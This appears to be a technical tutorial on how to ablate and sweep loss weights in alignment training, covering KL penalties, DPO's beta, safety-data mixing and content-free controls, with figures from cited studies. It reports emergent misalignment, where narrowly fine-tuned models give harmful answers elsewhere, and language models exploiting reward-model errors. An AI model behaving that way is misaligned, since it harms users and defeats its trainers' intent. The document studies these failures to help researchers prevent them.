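# Ablations and Sweeps of Loss Weights in Alignment Research: How to Tell Whether a Weight Matters

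## What a loss weight does, and four ways it can matter

A loss weight is a number that multiplies one term of a training objective, setting that term's strength relative to the others. A neural network learns through small adjustments to its parameters that lower a single number, the loss, which measures how badly its outputs fit the aims of training. Alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems behave as people intend, usually have more than one aim. They may want a chatbot that human raters like and that still writes normal prose, or one that learns a customer's task and stays harmless elsewhere. They commonly write one loss term for each aim, choose a weight for each term, and add up the weighted terms.

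Researchers usually check such a choice by training the model with and without the term, or by training it at several values of the weight, and comparing the results. Claims that a weight is essential, or that results are robust to it, rest on these experiments. The experiments are easy to overinterpret, partly because "this weight matters" can mean at least four different things.

### The forms of a weighted objective

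The simplest weighted objective is

L = L_task + λ·L_aux

where L_task is the loss on the main task, L_aux is an auxiliary term for some other aim, and λ (lambda) is the weight. At λ = 0 the auxiliary term vanishes. At each step the training algorithm moves the parameters against the gradient, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. The gradient of the sum is ∇L_task + λ·∇L_aux, so λ scales the pull of the auxiliary term on every update. If training runs until it settles, the two pulls cancel, and at that point a further small cut in L_aux costs λ times as much in L_task. The weight is therefore an exchange rate. The two terms seldom share a unit, though, so λ = 0.1 does not mean that the auxiliary aim is a tenth as important as the task.

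Other papers use a mixed form:

L = (1−α)·L_1 + α·L_2

with α (alpha) between 0 and 1. Dividing by 1−α recovers the additive form with λ = α/(1−α). An α of 0.5 corresponds to λ = 1, an α of 0.75 to λ = 3 and an α of 0.9 to λ = 9, so equal steps in α are very unequal steps in relative strength. Raising α also weakens the first term, whereas raising λ leaves L_task as it was.

### The KL penalty

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to raise a score that stands in for human approval. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on answers that paid labelers had written, then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which of several outputs labelers would prefer. In the last stage the reinforcement-learning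 algorithm PPO adjusted the language model to maximise

E[ r(x,y) − β·log( π_RL(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x) ) ] + γ·E_pretrain[ log π_RL(x) ]

Here x is a prompt, y is a response generated by the model in training, E is an average over prompts and responses, and r(x,y) is the reward model's score. π_RL(y|x) is the probability that the model in training assigns to the response, and π_SFT(y|x) is the probability that the reference model assigns to it. The reference model is the fine-tuned model from which this stage started. In the last term, x is ordinary pretraining text instead of a prompt. The objective has two weights, β (beta) on the penalty and γ (gamma) on the pretraining term. Training maximises the objective, so the penalty has a minus sign.

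The average of log(π_RL/π_SFT) over the trained model's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the trained model and the reference model. It is zero when they agree exactly and positive otherwise. A KL penalty lowers the objective as the trained model departs from the reference model. If training has doubled the probability of some response, the logarithm is about 0.69, and at β = 0.1 the penalty subtracts about 0.07 from that response's reward. Ouyang and colleagues added the penalty because a reward model only approximates what people like, and training a language model too hard on its score leads it to exploit the errors.

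### The DPO loss

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced in 2023, dispenses with the separate reward model. Kruzhilov (2026), in *Disentangling Optimization Scale from Preference Scale in DPO*, retraces the derivation. It starts from the RLHF objective, reward minus λ times the KL divergence from the reference model π_ref. The policy π that maximises this objective satisfies

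r(x,y) = λ·log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ) + a constant that depends only on x

so any trained model implies a reward. The next ingredient is the Bradley–Terry model of choice, in which the probability that a person prefers response y_w to response y_l is σ((r_w − r_l)/s). The function σ(z) = 1/(1+e^(−z)) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and s is the amount of noise in people's judgements. The constant cancels in the subtraction, and what remains is a loss on log-probabilities alone:

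L_DPO = −log σ(β·Δ)

Δ = [log π(y_w|x) − log π(y_l|x)] − [log π_ref(y_w|x) − log π_ref(y_l|x)]

The margin Δ measures how much more the trained model favours the preferred response over the rejected one than the reference model does. The coefficient β equals λ/s, which is the old KL weight under the usual convention s = 1. Lowering the loss from its starting value of 0.69 to 0.31 takes a margin of 10 at β = 0.1 but only 2 at β = 0.5. People therefore read a large β as keeping the model close to the reference, although β also scales the size of each update, which complicates that reading.

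DPO's β is unusual among these weights because it multiplies a quantity inside the loss's only term. Setting β to zero makes the loss log 2 for every model, so the gradient is zero and the model doesn't train. Researchers therefore can't compare DPO with and without β the way they can compare an objective with and without its λ-weighted penalty.

### The auxiliary confidence loss

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used the mixed form. They fine-tuned strong models on labels from much weaker ones, as a stand-in for the problem of humans supervising systems more capable than themselves. A strong student that simply imitates its supervisor also copies the supervisor's mistakes. Their loss for yes-or-no questions was

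L_conf = (1−α)·CE( f(x), f_w(x) ) + α·CE( f(x), f̂_t(x) )

CE is cross-entropy, the standard measure of how badly a predicted probability fits a target. f(x) is the student's probability of "yes" on input x, and f_w(x) is the weak supervisor's. f̂_t(x) is the student's own answer, rounded to 1 if f(x) exceeds a threshold t and to 0 otherwise, where t is set for each batch so that exactly half of the examples fall above it.

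Using the loss is equivalent to training on a blended target, (1−α)·f_w + α·f̂_t. Suppose a student puts 0.9 on "yes" where the supervisor puts 0.3. With the threshold at 0.5, the student's prediction counts as 1 in the blend. At α = 0 the target is 0.3, and training pushes the student towards "no". At α = 0.5 the target is 0.65, and at α = 0.75 it is 0.825, so the student can keep favouring "yes". Burns and colleagues did not hold α constant within a run. They raised it from 0 over the first fifth of training, to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the rest, so the value given for a weight is sometimes the end point of a schedule.

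### A weight set through data

The proportions of a training set can act as a loss weight even when no weight is written in the loss formula. If safety examples make up a share p of the fine-tuning data, the average loss per example is (1−p)·L_fine + p·L_safe, which is the mixed form again.

Kaczér, Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) varied such a share in *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models*. Fine-tuning a model on narrow harmful data, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, can make it give harmful answers on unrelated subjects, which is called emergent misalignment. As one defence, Kaczér and colleagues added harmless instruction-following examples equal to 1, 5, 20 or 50 per cent of the original fine-tuning set. For a set of 5,400 examples, 5 per cent adds 270, and 50 per cent adds 2,700, which makes p one third.

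The analogy with λ is imperfect because extra examples also lengthen training, and their content matters as well as their number. On the legal-advice data, adding a random 5 per cent left 2.33 per cent of answers to general questions misaligned. The figure was 0.79 per cent when the added 5 per cent instead consisted of examples that misaligned models predict much worse than an aligned model does, with refusals filtered out. Each figure comes from one run, so the difference is suggestive at most, but a sweep that varied only the share of extra examples could not have revealed it.

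### Ablations, sweeps, settings and seeds

An ablation compares training with a component and training without it. Krishnamachari (2026), in *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers*, also counts replacing a component with a simpler one, but for a loss weight the basic comparison is between a working value and zero. Interpretability researchers instead use "ablation" to mean switching off parts of a trained network. A sweep is a set of training runs that differ in one or more hyperparameters, which are numbers set before training, such as loss weights and the learning rate. Each combination of hyperparameter values is a setting. Kaczér and colleagues swept the weight of a KL penalty over 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1.0, which makes five settings if everything else is held fixed, or six with the unpenalised baseline.

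A seed is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the data. Runs that differ only in their seed produce different results, sometimes very different ones. Krishnamachari points out that even the same seed does not guarantee the same result on a graphics processor, because parallel additions can finish in a different order.

Three statistics describe this scatter, and papers often print one of them after a ± sign without saying which. Kaczér and colleagues fine-tuned a model five times on FoQA, a question-answering test in Faroese, and got a mean score of 40.68 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.71. The standard deviation says how far a typical run lies from the mean. For n runs with results x_i and mean x̄ it is

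s = √[ Σ(x_i − x̄)² / (n−1) ]

The standard error, s/√n, estimates how far the mean of the n runs is likely to be from the mean of a very large number of runs. Here it is 0.32. Adding seeds shrinks the standard error but leaves the standard deviation roughly unchanged, because doing more runs does not make individual runs less variable.

A 95 per cent confidence interval is a range around the mean, calculated from the standard error. For five runs with roughly bell-shaped scatter, it extends 2.78 standard errors either side of the mean, here from 39.8 to 41.6. If many teams each did five runs and calculated an interval this way, about 95 per cent of their intervals would contain the true mean. The interval is for the mean, not for individual runs, so a sixth run could easily fall outside it.

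### Four claims in one phrase

**Presence** is the claim that a working value gives a different result from zero on a specified outcome. Ouyang and colleagues trained some models with γ = 0 and others with the pretraining term switched on. The term greatly reduced the drops in score that RLHF had caused on public tests such as SQuAD (reading comprehension) and HellaSwag (commonsense completion), but labelers' preferences barely changed. Someone who looked only at labeler ratings would have concluded that γ has no effect, even though it matters for benchmark scores.

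**Sensitivity** is the claim that results change across the plausible range of values. Kaczér and colleagues provide a contrast between a KL penalty and LDIFS, which penalizes the squared distance between the trained model's internal activations and the original model's. The figures below are for a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on bad medical advice. They give the percentage of misaligned answers to general questions, where lower is better, and to medical questions, where a high figure means the model has learned its training task.

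| Weight λ | KL, general | KL, medical | LDIFS, general | LDIFS, medical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 19.75 | 51.73 | 19.75 | 51.73 |
| 0.01 | 15.38 | 53.43 | 21.17 | 52.43 |
| 0.03 | 10.25 | 52.53 | 21.29 | 52.30 |
| 0.1 | 1.58 | 35.77 | 21.67 | 53.27 |
| 0.3 | 0.00 | 6.60 | 20.42 | 51.33 |
| 1.0 | 0.00 | 0.79 | 20.21 | 51.27 |

Each figure comes from a single run, but the fall in the first KL column is so large and orderly that chance is unlikely to explain it. The LDIFS columns fluctuate only slightly, with no clear trend. The LDIFS weight shows neither presence nor sensitivity between 0.01 and 1.0, though these runs don't rule out an effect at 100.

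Presence and sensitivity can differ in real data too. In a smaller experiment with three seeds per setting, Kaczér and colleagues trained a model on school mathematics by reinforcement learning. Accuracy was 90.7 per cent without a KL penalty, 87.7 at a weight of 0.1, 78.3 at 0.3 and 61.3 at 1.0. Accuracy clearly changes over the whole range, but three seeds are too few to settle whether 0.1 differs from zero. The gap between those two settings is 3.0 points, with a standard error of about 1.7 based on the standard deviations they report.

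**Need for retuning** is the claim that the best value differs between models or datasets. On the insecure-code data, a KL weight of 0.03 cut general misalignment from 4.01 to 0.54 per cent and left in-domain learning almost intact. On the legal-advice data, the same weight cut it only from 25.29 to 18.38 per cent. The useful value also seems to depend on model size. When 5 per cent of selected safety examples were added to the medical data, 1.48 per cent of general answers were misaligned in the 7-billion-parameter model and 7.89 per cent in the 32-billion-parameter model. The larger model needed 20 per cent safety examples to get down to 1.17 per cent. These are also single runs, but a developer who copied either weight from one case to the other would be taking a risk. Burns and colleagues used two maximum values of α because they believed that students of different sizes need different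 weights, but using two values does not by itself show that they were right.

**Better trade-off** is the claim that the term gives combinations of outcomes unavailable without it. It is the most demanding of the four claims, and I think it is what most readers take "matters" to mean. In the table, a KL weight of 0.1 nearly eliminates general misalignment but loses almost a third of the medical learning. The 5 per cent of selected examples gave a similar general misalignment of 1.48 per cent with medical learning at 52.35, and no KL weight in the sweep came near that combination. Whether the KL penalty itself offers a better trade-off remains open, since a shorter run or a lower learning rate might reduce misalignment as much with the same loss of medical learning.

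One of these claims can be true when another is false, as in this invented example. A team adds a safety term to the training of a chat assistant and counts harmful replies. Without the term, the rate is 12 per cent. At weights of 0.1, 0.3, 1 and 3, it is 3.1, 2.9, 3.0 and 3.0 per cent, with a standard deviation between seeds of 0.3 points. The presence claim is true, but there is no sign of sensitivity from 0.1 to 3. The team could correctly call the term essential or call the results robust to its weight. A developer who took "robust" to mean "dispensable" and dropped the term would release a model with four times as many harmful replies. Now suppose the team also finds that stopping ordinary training early gives 3 per cent harmful replies and an equally helpful assistant. The term still works as well as before, but the trade-off claim is false, and the team could do without the term.

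## How to design the sweep

### The claim and the result that would refute it

A sweep can settle a claim only if some possible result would contradict the claim. "The KL weight matters" is too vague, since a team could find support for it in almost any results. Krishnamachari advises researchers to write a falsifiable hypothesis before the first run, choose one primary outcome, and commit in advance to the test conditions. For a loss weight, they should also set the smallest difference of interest, the smallest change in an outcome that would alter a decision.

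In this invented example, a team fine-tunes a chat model to answer questions about income tax and notices that the new model gives more harmful answers on other subjects than the original did. The team adds a KL penalty with weight λ, using the original model as the reference model. The primary outcome is the harmful-answer rate, which is the percentage of answers to 500 prompts unrelated to tax that are harmful. The team also measures task accuracy, which is the percentage of held-out tax questions the model answers correctly.

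The team sets the smallest difference of interest at 5 percentage points for both outcomes. Computing the penalty slows training because the reference model has to run alongside the trained one at every step. The team would accept this for a 5-point fall in harmful answers but not for a 2-point fall. A statistical formula can't supply this threshold, because it depends on what the team would do with the result. The team can now test the claim that at some λ between 0.01 and 1, the harmful-answer rate is at least 5 points lower than at λ = 0 and task accuracy is less than 5 points lower. The team would abandon the claim if the fall in harmful answers were clearly smaller than 5 points at every λ that preserves accuracy. If the results were too noisy to distinguish a 1-point fall from an 8-point fall, the claim would remain unresolved.

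The team also checks that its test can detect a change of this size. At a true rate of 20 per cent, the standard error with 500 prompts is √(0.2 × 0.8 / 500), or 1.8 percentage points. With 50 prompts it would be 5.7 points, more than the difference the team cares about. Variation between training runs adds further error in both cases.

Other claims about the same weight need other runs:

| Claim about λ | Runs needed | Result that would refute it |
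|---|---|---|
| Presence | λ = 0 and several positive values | No positive value changes the harmful-answer rate by 5 points |
| Robustness from 0.01 to 1 | Several values across that range | Two of the values give rates at least 5 points apart |
| Need for retuning | The same sweep on two models | One value comes within 5 points of the best on both models |
| Better trade-off | The λ sweep and a sweep of a rival method, such as stopping earlier | The rival comes within 5 points of every λ on both outcomes |

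### Which hyperparameters to vary, tune or hold fixed

The researcher next decides how to treat every other hyperparameter in the training setup. *A scientific approach to improving model performance*, a chapter of Google's Deep Learning Tuning Playbook, sorts hyperparameters into three categories. Scientific hyperparameters are those whose effect the researcher wants to measure. Nuisance hyperparameters are those the researcher has to retune at each value of the scientific hyperparameter to make the comparison fair. Fixed hyperparameters keep one value throughout, so the conclusion may not hold at other values.

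A hyperparameter's category depends on the claim being tested. Google gives the example of dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training so that the network memorises less. A researcher deciding whether to use dropout at all treats "dropout or no dropout" as scientific and the dropout rate as a nuisance. Similarly, to test presence, the tax team should treat the inclusion of the penalty as scientific and λ as a nuisance, and compare the best λ with zero. To test robustness, it should treat λ itself as scientific and report the result at every value.

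Each nuisance hyperparameter added to a sweep multiplies the number of runs. Six values of λ with four learning rates each make 24 settings, and three batch sizes make it 72, before any repeats with new seeds. If the team can run only 24 settings, each λ gets four of the twelve combinations of learning rate and batch size, and a good λ may rank below a worse one because none of its four combinations suits it. Google warns that tuning too many nuisance hyperparameters can lead to wrong conclusions in this way.

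Fixing a hyperparameter requires no extra runs, but it makes the result conditional on the value chosen. Google recommends fixing a hyperparameter when that limitation is less of a problem than the extra runs needed to tune it, and warns that fixing does the most harm when the hyperparameter interacts strongly with the scientific hyperparameter. The learning rate usually does, so the tax team tunes it at each λ. The team fixes the base model, dataset, batch size and number of training steps.

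A recommended weight can depend on another setting that was held fixed. In InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues chose γ = 27.8 for the pretraining term, with eight pretraining examples for every reinforcement-learning episode. With four examples and the same coefficient, the model's loss on pretraining text often rose during training. Preliminary runs with 32 got better human ratings but took several times as long. Anyone who reuses 27.8 therefore also needs the ratio of eight to reproduce the setting.

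Some hyperparameters exist only when the loss term is switched on. A KL penalty requires choosing a reference model and perhaps a schedule for λ, and neither applies when λ = 0. Google calls these conditional hyperparameters and cautions against treating two of them as equivalent because they share a name. The β of PPO-based RLHF and the β of DPO are a good example.

The playbook has limits as a guide to alignment training. Google presents it as its contributors' opinions at the time of writing and assumes supervised learning or something similar. In reinforcement learning the model generates its own training data, so a change in λ also changes what the model trains on. Google also picks the best run by validation error alone, whereas the tax team has two outcomes. If the team chose each learning rate by the harmful-answer rate alone, it might pick one so low that the model barely learned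 any tax and so barely changed. Similarly, Google warns that anything that makes training worse can act as a regulariser, so picking the best run can favour poor training. The team needs to write down its selection rule before the first run.

Machines, software versions and automated graders can also affect results. If the team runs λ = 0 one week and the positive values the next, and the provider updates the grading model in between, the update will look like an effect of λ. Krishnamachari recommends running the settings in random order, and running every setting on each machine or dataset split so that settings can be compared within the same machine or split.

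### Zero, logarithmic spacing and both ends

The tax team sweeps λ over 0, 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1, with each positive value about three times the one before. The weight multiplies a gradient, so ratios matter more than differences. Going from 0.01 to 0.02 doubles the penalty's gradient, while going from 0.91 to 0.92 increases it by about 1 per cent. The team's five positive values cover a hundredfold range, whereas five evenly spaced values up to 1 (0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 and 1) would cover only a fivefold range.

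For a weight α in the mixed form, it is better to space the ratio α/(1−α) logarithmically and convert back to α. The team's positive λ values correspond to α of about 0.01, 0.03, 0.09, 0.23 and 0.5. A sweep of α over 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 covers ratios only from 0.11 to 9.

The sweep has to include zero, because that run is the ablation, but zero can't be plotted on a logarithmic axis. Ouyang and colleagues drew it as a separate horizontal line, which works well. Many orders of magnitude lie between zero and 0.01, so if λ = 0.01 already has the full effect, the team should try 0.001 and 0.0001 to look for the threshold below it.

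The range should run from weights low enough that results are indistinguishable from those at zero to weights high enough that task learning collapses or training diverges. The KL sweep by Kaczér and colleagues went high enough, since a weight of 1.0 left almost no medical learning. Their LDIFS sweep didn't, because nothing changed at any weight. A pilot with one run at each power of ten from 0.0001 to 100 takes seven runs and usually shows where in the range results change.

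Google treats a search range as suspicious if the best result lies close to its boundary. If a sweep ends at λ = 1 and that value does best, the true best could be 3 or 30. The remedy is to extend the range in that direction until the best value has worse ones on both sides. If the best runs are just below a weight above which every run diverges, instability may be the limit, and a lower learning rate might make larger weights usable. The team should therefore mark diverged runs on its plot instead of dropping them.

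The edge warning needs two qualifications for a KL weight. The range can't extend below zero, because a negative λ would reward the model for departing from the reference, so a best value of zero calls for testing smaller positive values. The harmful-answer rate on its own will probably be lowest at the top of any range, because a large enough λ returns the original chat model. The warning therefore makes sense only for a criterion that includes task accuracy, and the range can stop once accuracy has fallen to the original model's level.

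Ouyang and colleagues published sweeps of both of InstructGPT's loss weights in 2022. With the pretraining term included, human ratings were poor at KL coefficients of 0 and 2, and best around 0.01 to 0.02. A researcher who had tested only 0 and 2 might have concluded that the KL penalty was useless. Testing a presence claim therefore requires several positive values, even though the claim only compares training with and without the term.

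Their sweep of the pretraining coefficient γ covered a very different range. On the 1.3-billion-parameter model, the drops in public benchmark performance disappeared once γ reached 20 or more, although some benchmarks were more sensitive than others. The reward on validation prompts fell as γ rose. They chose 27.8, which seemed to work well up to 175 billion parameters, and human ratings barely depended on the exact value. The useful γ was over a thousand times the useful KL coefficient because the two terms have different scales. A standard grid from 0.01 to 1 would have ended well below the 20 needed to eliminate the drops.

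Values in the hundreds can be reasonable when a hyperparameter enters the loss in an unusual way, such as an exponent. In *Ignore the KL Penalty!*, Vassoyan, Beau and Plaud (2025) trained a small GPT-2 model on sums of up to seven digits, then used reinforcement learning to teach it eight-digit sums. They multiplied the KL penalty on each token by the pretrained model's certainty, a number between 0 and 1, raised to an exponent. An exponent of zero gives the ordinary penalty, and a larger one relaxes it where the pretrained model is unsure, mostly at the few tokens where it has to handle the extra digit.

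They tried exponents from 10 to 10,000 with nine seeds each. From 10 to 500, accuracy was slightly better than with the ordinary penalty, and it was highest at 500. It was lower from 1,000 and drastically lower at 10,000. Such large exponents are less strange when the model's certainty is close to 1. Suppose it is 0.999 on routine tokens and 0.87 on critical ones, roughly the gap that Vassoyan and colleagues measured. An exponent of 10 leaves 99 per cent of the penalty on routine tokens and 25 per cent on critical ones. An exponent of 500 leaves 61 per cent and practically nothing. At 10,000 the penalty has practically vanished on both, so it no longer restrains the model on routine tokens either.

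Performance clearly broke down at the high end of this sweep but not at the low end, where an exponent of 10 still did slightly better than the ordinary penalty. The wide error margins make the ranking between 10 and 500 uncertain, and Vassoyan and colleagues expect the useful range to differ on other problems. They list only one KL coefficient, 5, for comparing the two penalties. A smaller coefficient would also relax the ordinary penalty on critical tokens, so a fair test of the exponent would tune the coefficient for both penalties.

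### One at a time, leave one out, or every combination

When a training objective has several weighted terms, researchers have to decide which combinations to run. They can add each term alone to a baseline that has none of them (a one-at-a-time design) or remove each term alone from the complete recipe (a leave-one-out design). Each design takes k + 1 settings for k terms. A full factorial design includes every combination of on and off, which takes 2^k settings, or four for two terms and 32 for five.

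The cheaper designs can mislead when terms do each other's work. In a separate invented case, a developer uses a KL penalty and a set of safety examples, and measures the percentage of harmful answers:

| | No safety examples | Safety examples |
|---|---|---|
| No KL penalty | 20 | 6 |
| KL penalty | 6 | 5 |

Leave-one-out measures what a term adds when the others are present, so it can make two terms look useless when either one alone would achieve nearly as much as both. Removing only the penalty from the complete recipe raises the rate from 5 to 6 per cent, and so does removing only the safety examples. A developer who dropped both on that evidence would end up with a rate of 20 per cent.

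The penalty changes the rate by −14 points without safety examples and by −1 point with them. Statisticians call this 13-point difference an interaction, and it would be zero if the terms worked independently. The penalty's average effect, −7.5 points, matches neither effect, so the developer should report all four numbers.

One-at-a-time designs have the opposite weakness. If the four rates were 20 with neither term, 19 with either alone and 5 with both, a developer who added each term alone would see little reason to keep either and would miss the combination.

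A large-scale example comes from *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), which tests the components of a recipe for training language models to reason. One component is higher numerical precision (32 bits) in the model's final layer. Adding it to the baseline raised the estimated ceiling on the pass rate from 0.52 to 0.61, but removing it from the complete recipe made little difference on the same 8-billion-parameter model. The increase is well outside the margin of error for such ceilings, which was about 0.02 based on three repeat runs of the complete recipe. Precision probably matters less in the complete recipe because its loss is less vulnerable to small numerical mismatches. But the recipe also differs from the baseline in several other ways, and only a factorial design could have isolated the cause.

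The researchers kept the precision fix, arguing that a component can look redundant in one recipe and be decisive in another. Removing the fix from a larger model with a different design did hurt, which supports their argument. Someone could use the same argument to keep any component whose ablation shows no benefit, but it is persuasive here because the researchers ran the extra test.

They didn't test every combination because it would have taken too much compute. Each leave-one-out run took 16,000 GPU-hours. For six on/off choices, a leave-one-out design needs seven runs, or 112,000 GPU-hours, and a full factorial needs 64 runs, or just over a million. A sensible compromise is to leave out each choice on its own, then leave out together any pair that might have the same effect. A KL penalty, safety examples and early stopping all limit how far a model drifts, so pairs of them are obvious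 candidates.

*JustRL* (2025) tested two modifications to a simple recipe for a 1.5-billion-parameter model. The unmodified recipe reached 55 per cent on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition. Adding a penalty for overlong answers, which had helped in another recipe called DAPO, reduced the score to 50 per cent, and adding the second modification as well reduced it to 45. The paper reports no score for the second modification alone, so we can't tell whether it is harmful by itself or only in combination with the penalty. The competition has 30 problems, so each 5-point drop is worth one and a half problems, and the pattern needs repeating before anyone relies on it.

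When one term is switched off, the remaining terms might do better at new weights, so holding their weights constant can make the comparison unfair. Ouyang and colleagues tested whether a stronger KL penalty could replace the pretraining term by setting γ to zero on the 1.3-billion-parameter model and sweeping the KL coefficient in logarithmic steps up to 2.0, a hundred times its default. The drops in benchmark performance remained, and the validation reward fell sharply at large coefficients. For that model size, the sweep answers the objection that a larger penalty might have compensated for the missing term, which an ablation at the default coefficient alone would have left open.

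### Keeping the term but removing its content

Adding a term to a loss does more than supply information. It changes the size and noise of the updates, may add training examples, and may simply restrain the model. An ablation against zero removes all of this at once. To find out how much of an effect comes from the information, researchers can run a content-free control: they keep the term at equal strength but shuffle its labels or rewards, so that these no longer say anything about the examples they're attached to. The total effect then splits into two parts:

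(full term − zero) = (full term − shuffled term) + (shuffled term − zero)

The first part on the right is the contribution of the content. The second is the contribution of everything else.

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) ran a control of this kind in *Spurious Rewards*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics, by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program gives an answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. This training raised the model's accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, by 29.1 points from 49.4 per cent. When they replaced the rewards with coin flips and kept everything else constant, accuracy still rose by 21.4 points. The correctness of the rewards therefore accounts for only 7.7 of the 29.1 points on this model and benchmark.

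They also ran the equivalent of an ordinary ablation, with the probability of a reward set to zero. They trained with GRPO, which samples a group of answers to each question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the group's standard deviation. When every reward is zero, this gives no learning signal, so the model did not change. With this run as the only baseline, they would have attributed the whole gain to the correct rewards.

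Replacing correct rewards with coin flips also changes which questions the model trains on. When a model gets every answer to an easy question right, correct rewards are all 1 and produce no update, but eight coin flips all match only about once in 128 groups, so random rewards usually do produce one. Shuffling the real rewards among the answers to the same question would avoid this mismatch because it preserves each group's average and spread. The mismatch probably doesn't explain the result, since Shao and colleagues also saw gains of 15 to 20 points when they set the probability of a reward to 0.001, 0.3 and 0.7.

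In the same study, however, random rewards did little for Llama and OLMo models or made them worse. Correct rewards also had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, which postdates the models' training data. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reproduces the contrast between Qwen and Llama on MATH-500, and adds that the Qwen model's starting score was probably too low because the prompt format didn't suit it. If so, part of the gain came from adapting to the format, which almost any training could achieve.

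Researchers still disagree about why random rewards help. Shao and colleagues point to clipping, which in GRPO limits how much an update can change a token's probability. The limit is proportional to the token's current probability, so a likely token can gain more than an unlikely one, and training can amplify what the model already tends to do. The share of Qwen's answers that used computer code in their reasoning rose from 65 per cent to over 90. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, calculated that this bias is too small for the model to learn from directly, and reported gains from random rewards on Llama models too. Another explanation is that Qwen had already seen the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of work on unreliable rewards, cites evidence that Qwen, given 60 per cent of each problem's text, could reconstruct the rest for 54.6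 per cent of MATH-500, against 3.8 per cent for a Llama model. The review treats the question as open, since the studies differ in prompts, clipping and models.

A researcher can design a sweep before that question is answered, but should expect the control to have an effect and run it alongside a weight of zero, preferably on more than one family of models. The content of the prompts can still affect the results when the rewards are random. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) describes random-reward training on strings of random tokens, with and without an instruction to solve a mathematics problem, and the results differed sharply.

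Shuffling also has side effects in other losses. If a researcher flips DPO's preference labels at random, each pair of responses contributes, on average, −½·[log σ(βΔ) + log σ(−βΔ)] to the loss. This is smallest at Δ = 0, so the shuffled loss pulls the model back towards the reference on those pairs. In ordinary supervised training, shuffled labels teach the model wrong answers, so the real term may look valuable by comparison merely because it does no harm. Comparing both the real and shuffled versions with a run at weight zero shows whether this has happened.

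A KL penalty is based on the reference model's predictions and has no labels to shuffle, so the tax team could instead replace it with a penalty on the squared distance between the model's parameters and their starting values. The team would tune the new penalty until the model ended up as far from the reference, in KL divergence, as it did under the KL penalty. If the harmful-answer rate and task accuracy both came out within 5 points of their original values, the team would have good reason to think that almost any kind of restraint would work about as well.

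## How to separate the weight from the learning rate and the scale of the loss

Changing a loss weight usually changes both the balance between the terms and the size of the training updates. The learning rate, which multiplies the gradient at each step, also affects the size of the updates, so a sweep run at a single learning rate mixes two effects. Suppose the tax team finds fewer harmful answers at λ = 0.3 than at zero. The penalty may have steered the model away from harmful answers, or the model may have learned less in the same number of steps. The team therefore treats the learning rate as a nuisance hyperparameter. The confound is easiest to see in DPO, where the coefficient β scales the gradient of the whole loss.

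### How β scales the update in DPO

For one pair of responses, the DPO loss L = −log σ(βΔ) equals log(1 + e^(−βΔ)). Differentiating it with respect to the margin Δ gives

dL/dΔ = −β·e^(−βΔ) / (1 + e^(−βΔ)) = −β·σ(−βΔ)

The factor σ(−βΔ) shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs the model already separates well contribute little. The β in front multiplies the whole gradient. At the start of training the model is identical to the reference, so Δ = 0, σ(0) = ½ and the gradient is −β/2. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves the parameters by the learning rate times the gradient, so cutting β from 0.1 to 0.01 makes the first step ten times smaller.

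This conflicts with the usual reading of β, in which a small value lets the model move further from the reference. The usual reading is right about where training would end up if it ran long enough, because with a small β the factor σ(−βΔ) stays near ½ until the margin is large. But the model also gets there more slowly. Kruzhilov combines the two effects by assuming that training on a pair effectively stops once the size of the gradient falls to a tolerance τ (tau). The tolerance stands in for noise, a decaying learning rate and a limited number of steps. Setting β·σ(−βΔ) equal to τ and solving for Δ takes three lines:

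1 / (1 + e^(βΔ)) = τ/β

e^(βΔ) = β/τ − 1

Δ* = (1/β)·log(β/τ − 1)

If β is 2τ or less, the gradient starts at or below the tolerance and the model doesn't move. Above 2τ, the margin first rises with β and then falls, because the logarithm grows slowly while 1/β keeps shrinking. Setting the derivative of Δ* to zero, with v = β/τ − 1, gives log v = 1 + 1/v, which holds at v ≈ 3.59, so the peak is at β ≈ 4.6τ.

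With τ = 0.001, the formula gives these margins:

| β | Final margin Δ* |
|---|---|
| 0.002 | 0 |
| 0.003 | 231 |
| 0.0046 | 278 |
| 0.01 | 220 |
| 0.1 | 46 |

A researcher who tested only β values of 0.01 and 0.1 would conclude that a larger β keeps the model closer to the reference, while one who tested only 0.002 and 0.0046 would conclude the opposite.

### The experiment on Qwen3-4B

Kruzhilov checked these predictions by training Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion parameters, on a public set of preference pairs called HelpSteer3. The runs used plain SGD at a learning rate of 0.0002, with five seeds for each value of β. The initial gradient divided by β was constant to within about 2 per cent over a 20-fold range of β. The final KL divergence from the reference model rose and then fell:

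| β | Final KL per token |
|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.04 |
| 0.001 | 0.35 |
| 0.002 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.54 |

On a finer grid of 14 values, most of them run with fewer seeds, the peak was about 1.00, for β between 0.0025 and 0.003. At β = 0.3, the KL was only 0.01.

The constant ratio follows from the derivative, so it mainly confirms that the code matches the algebra. The rise and fall in KL is stronger evidence because the differences are far larger than the spread between seeds. The stopping formula is only a rough guide. Kruzhilov estimated τ at about 0.0006 from the location of the peak, so that location is not evidence for the formula. With this τ, the formula implies no movement at β = 0.001, but the KL reached 0.35 there. The formula also describes a single pair of responses, with a peak margin of about 460, whereas the average margin over the validation pairs peaked at 152.

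The work is a single-author preprint, and its largest model has 4 billion parameters. It also uses plain SGD, while most people train language models with AdamW, which partly masks the effect.

### Multiplying the whole loss by a constant

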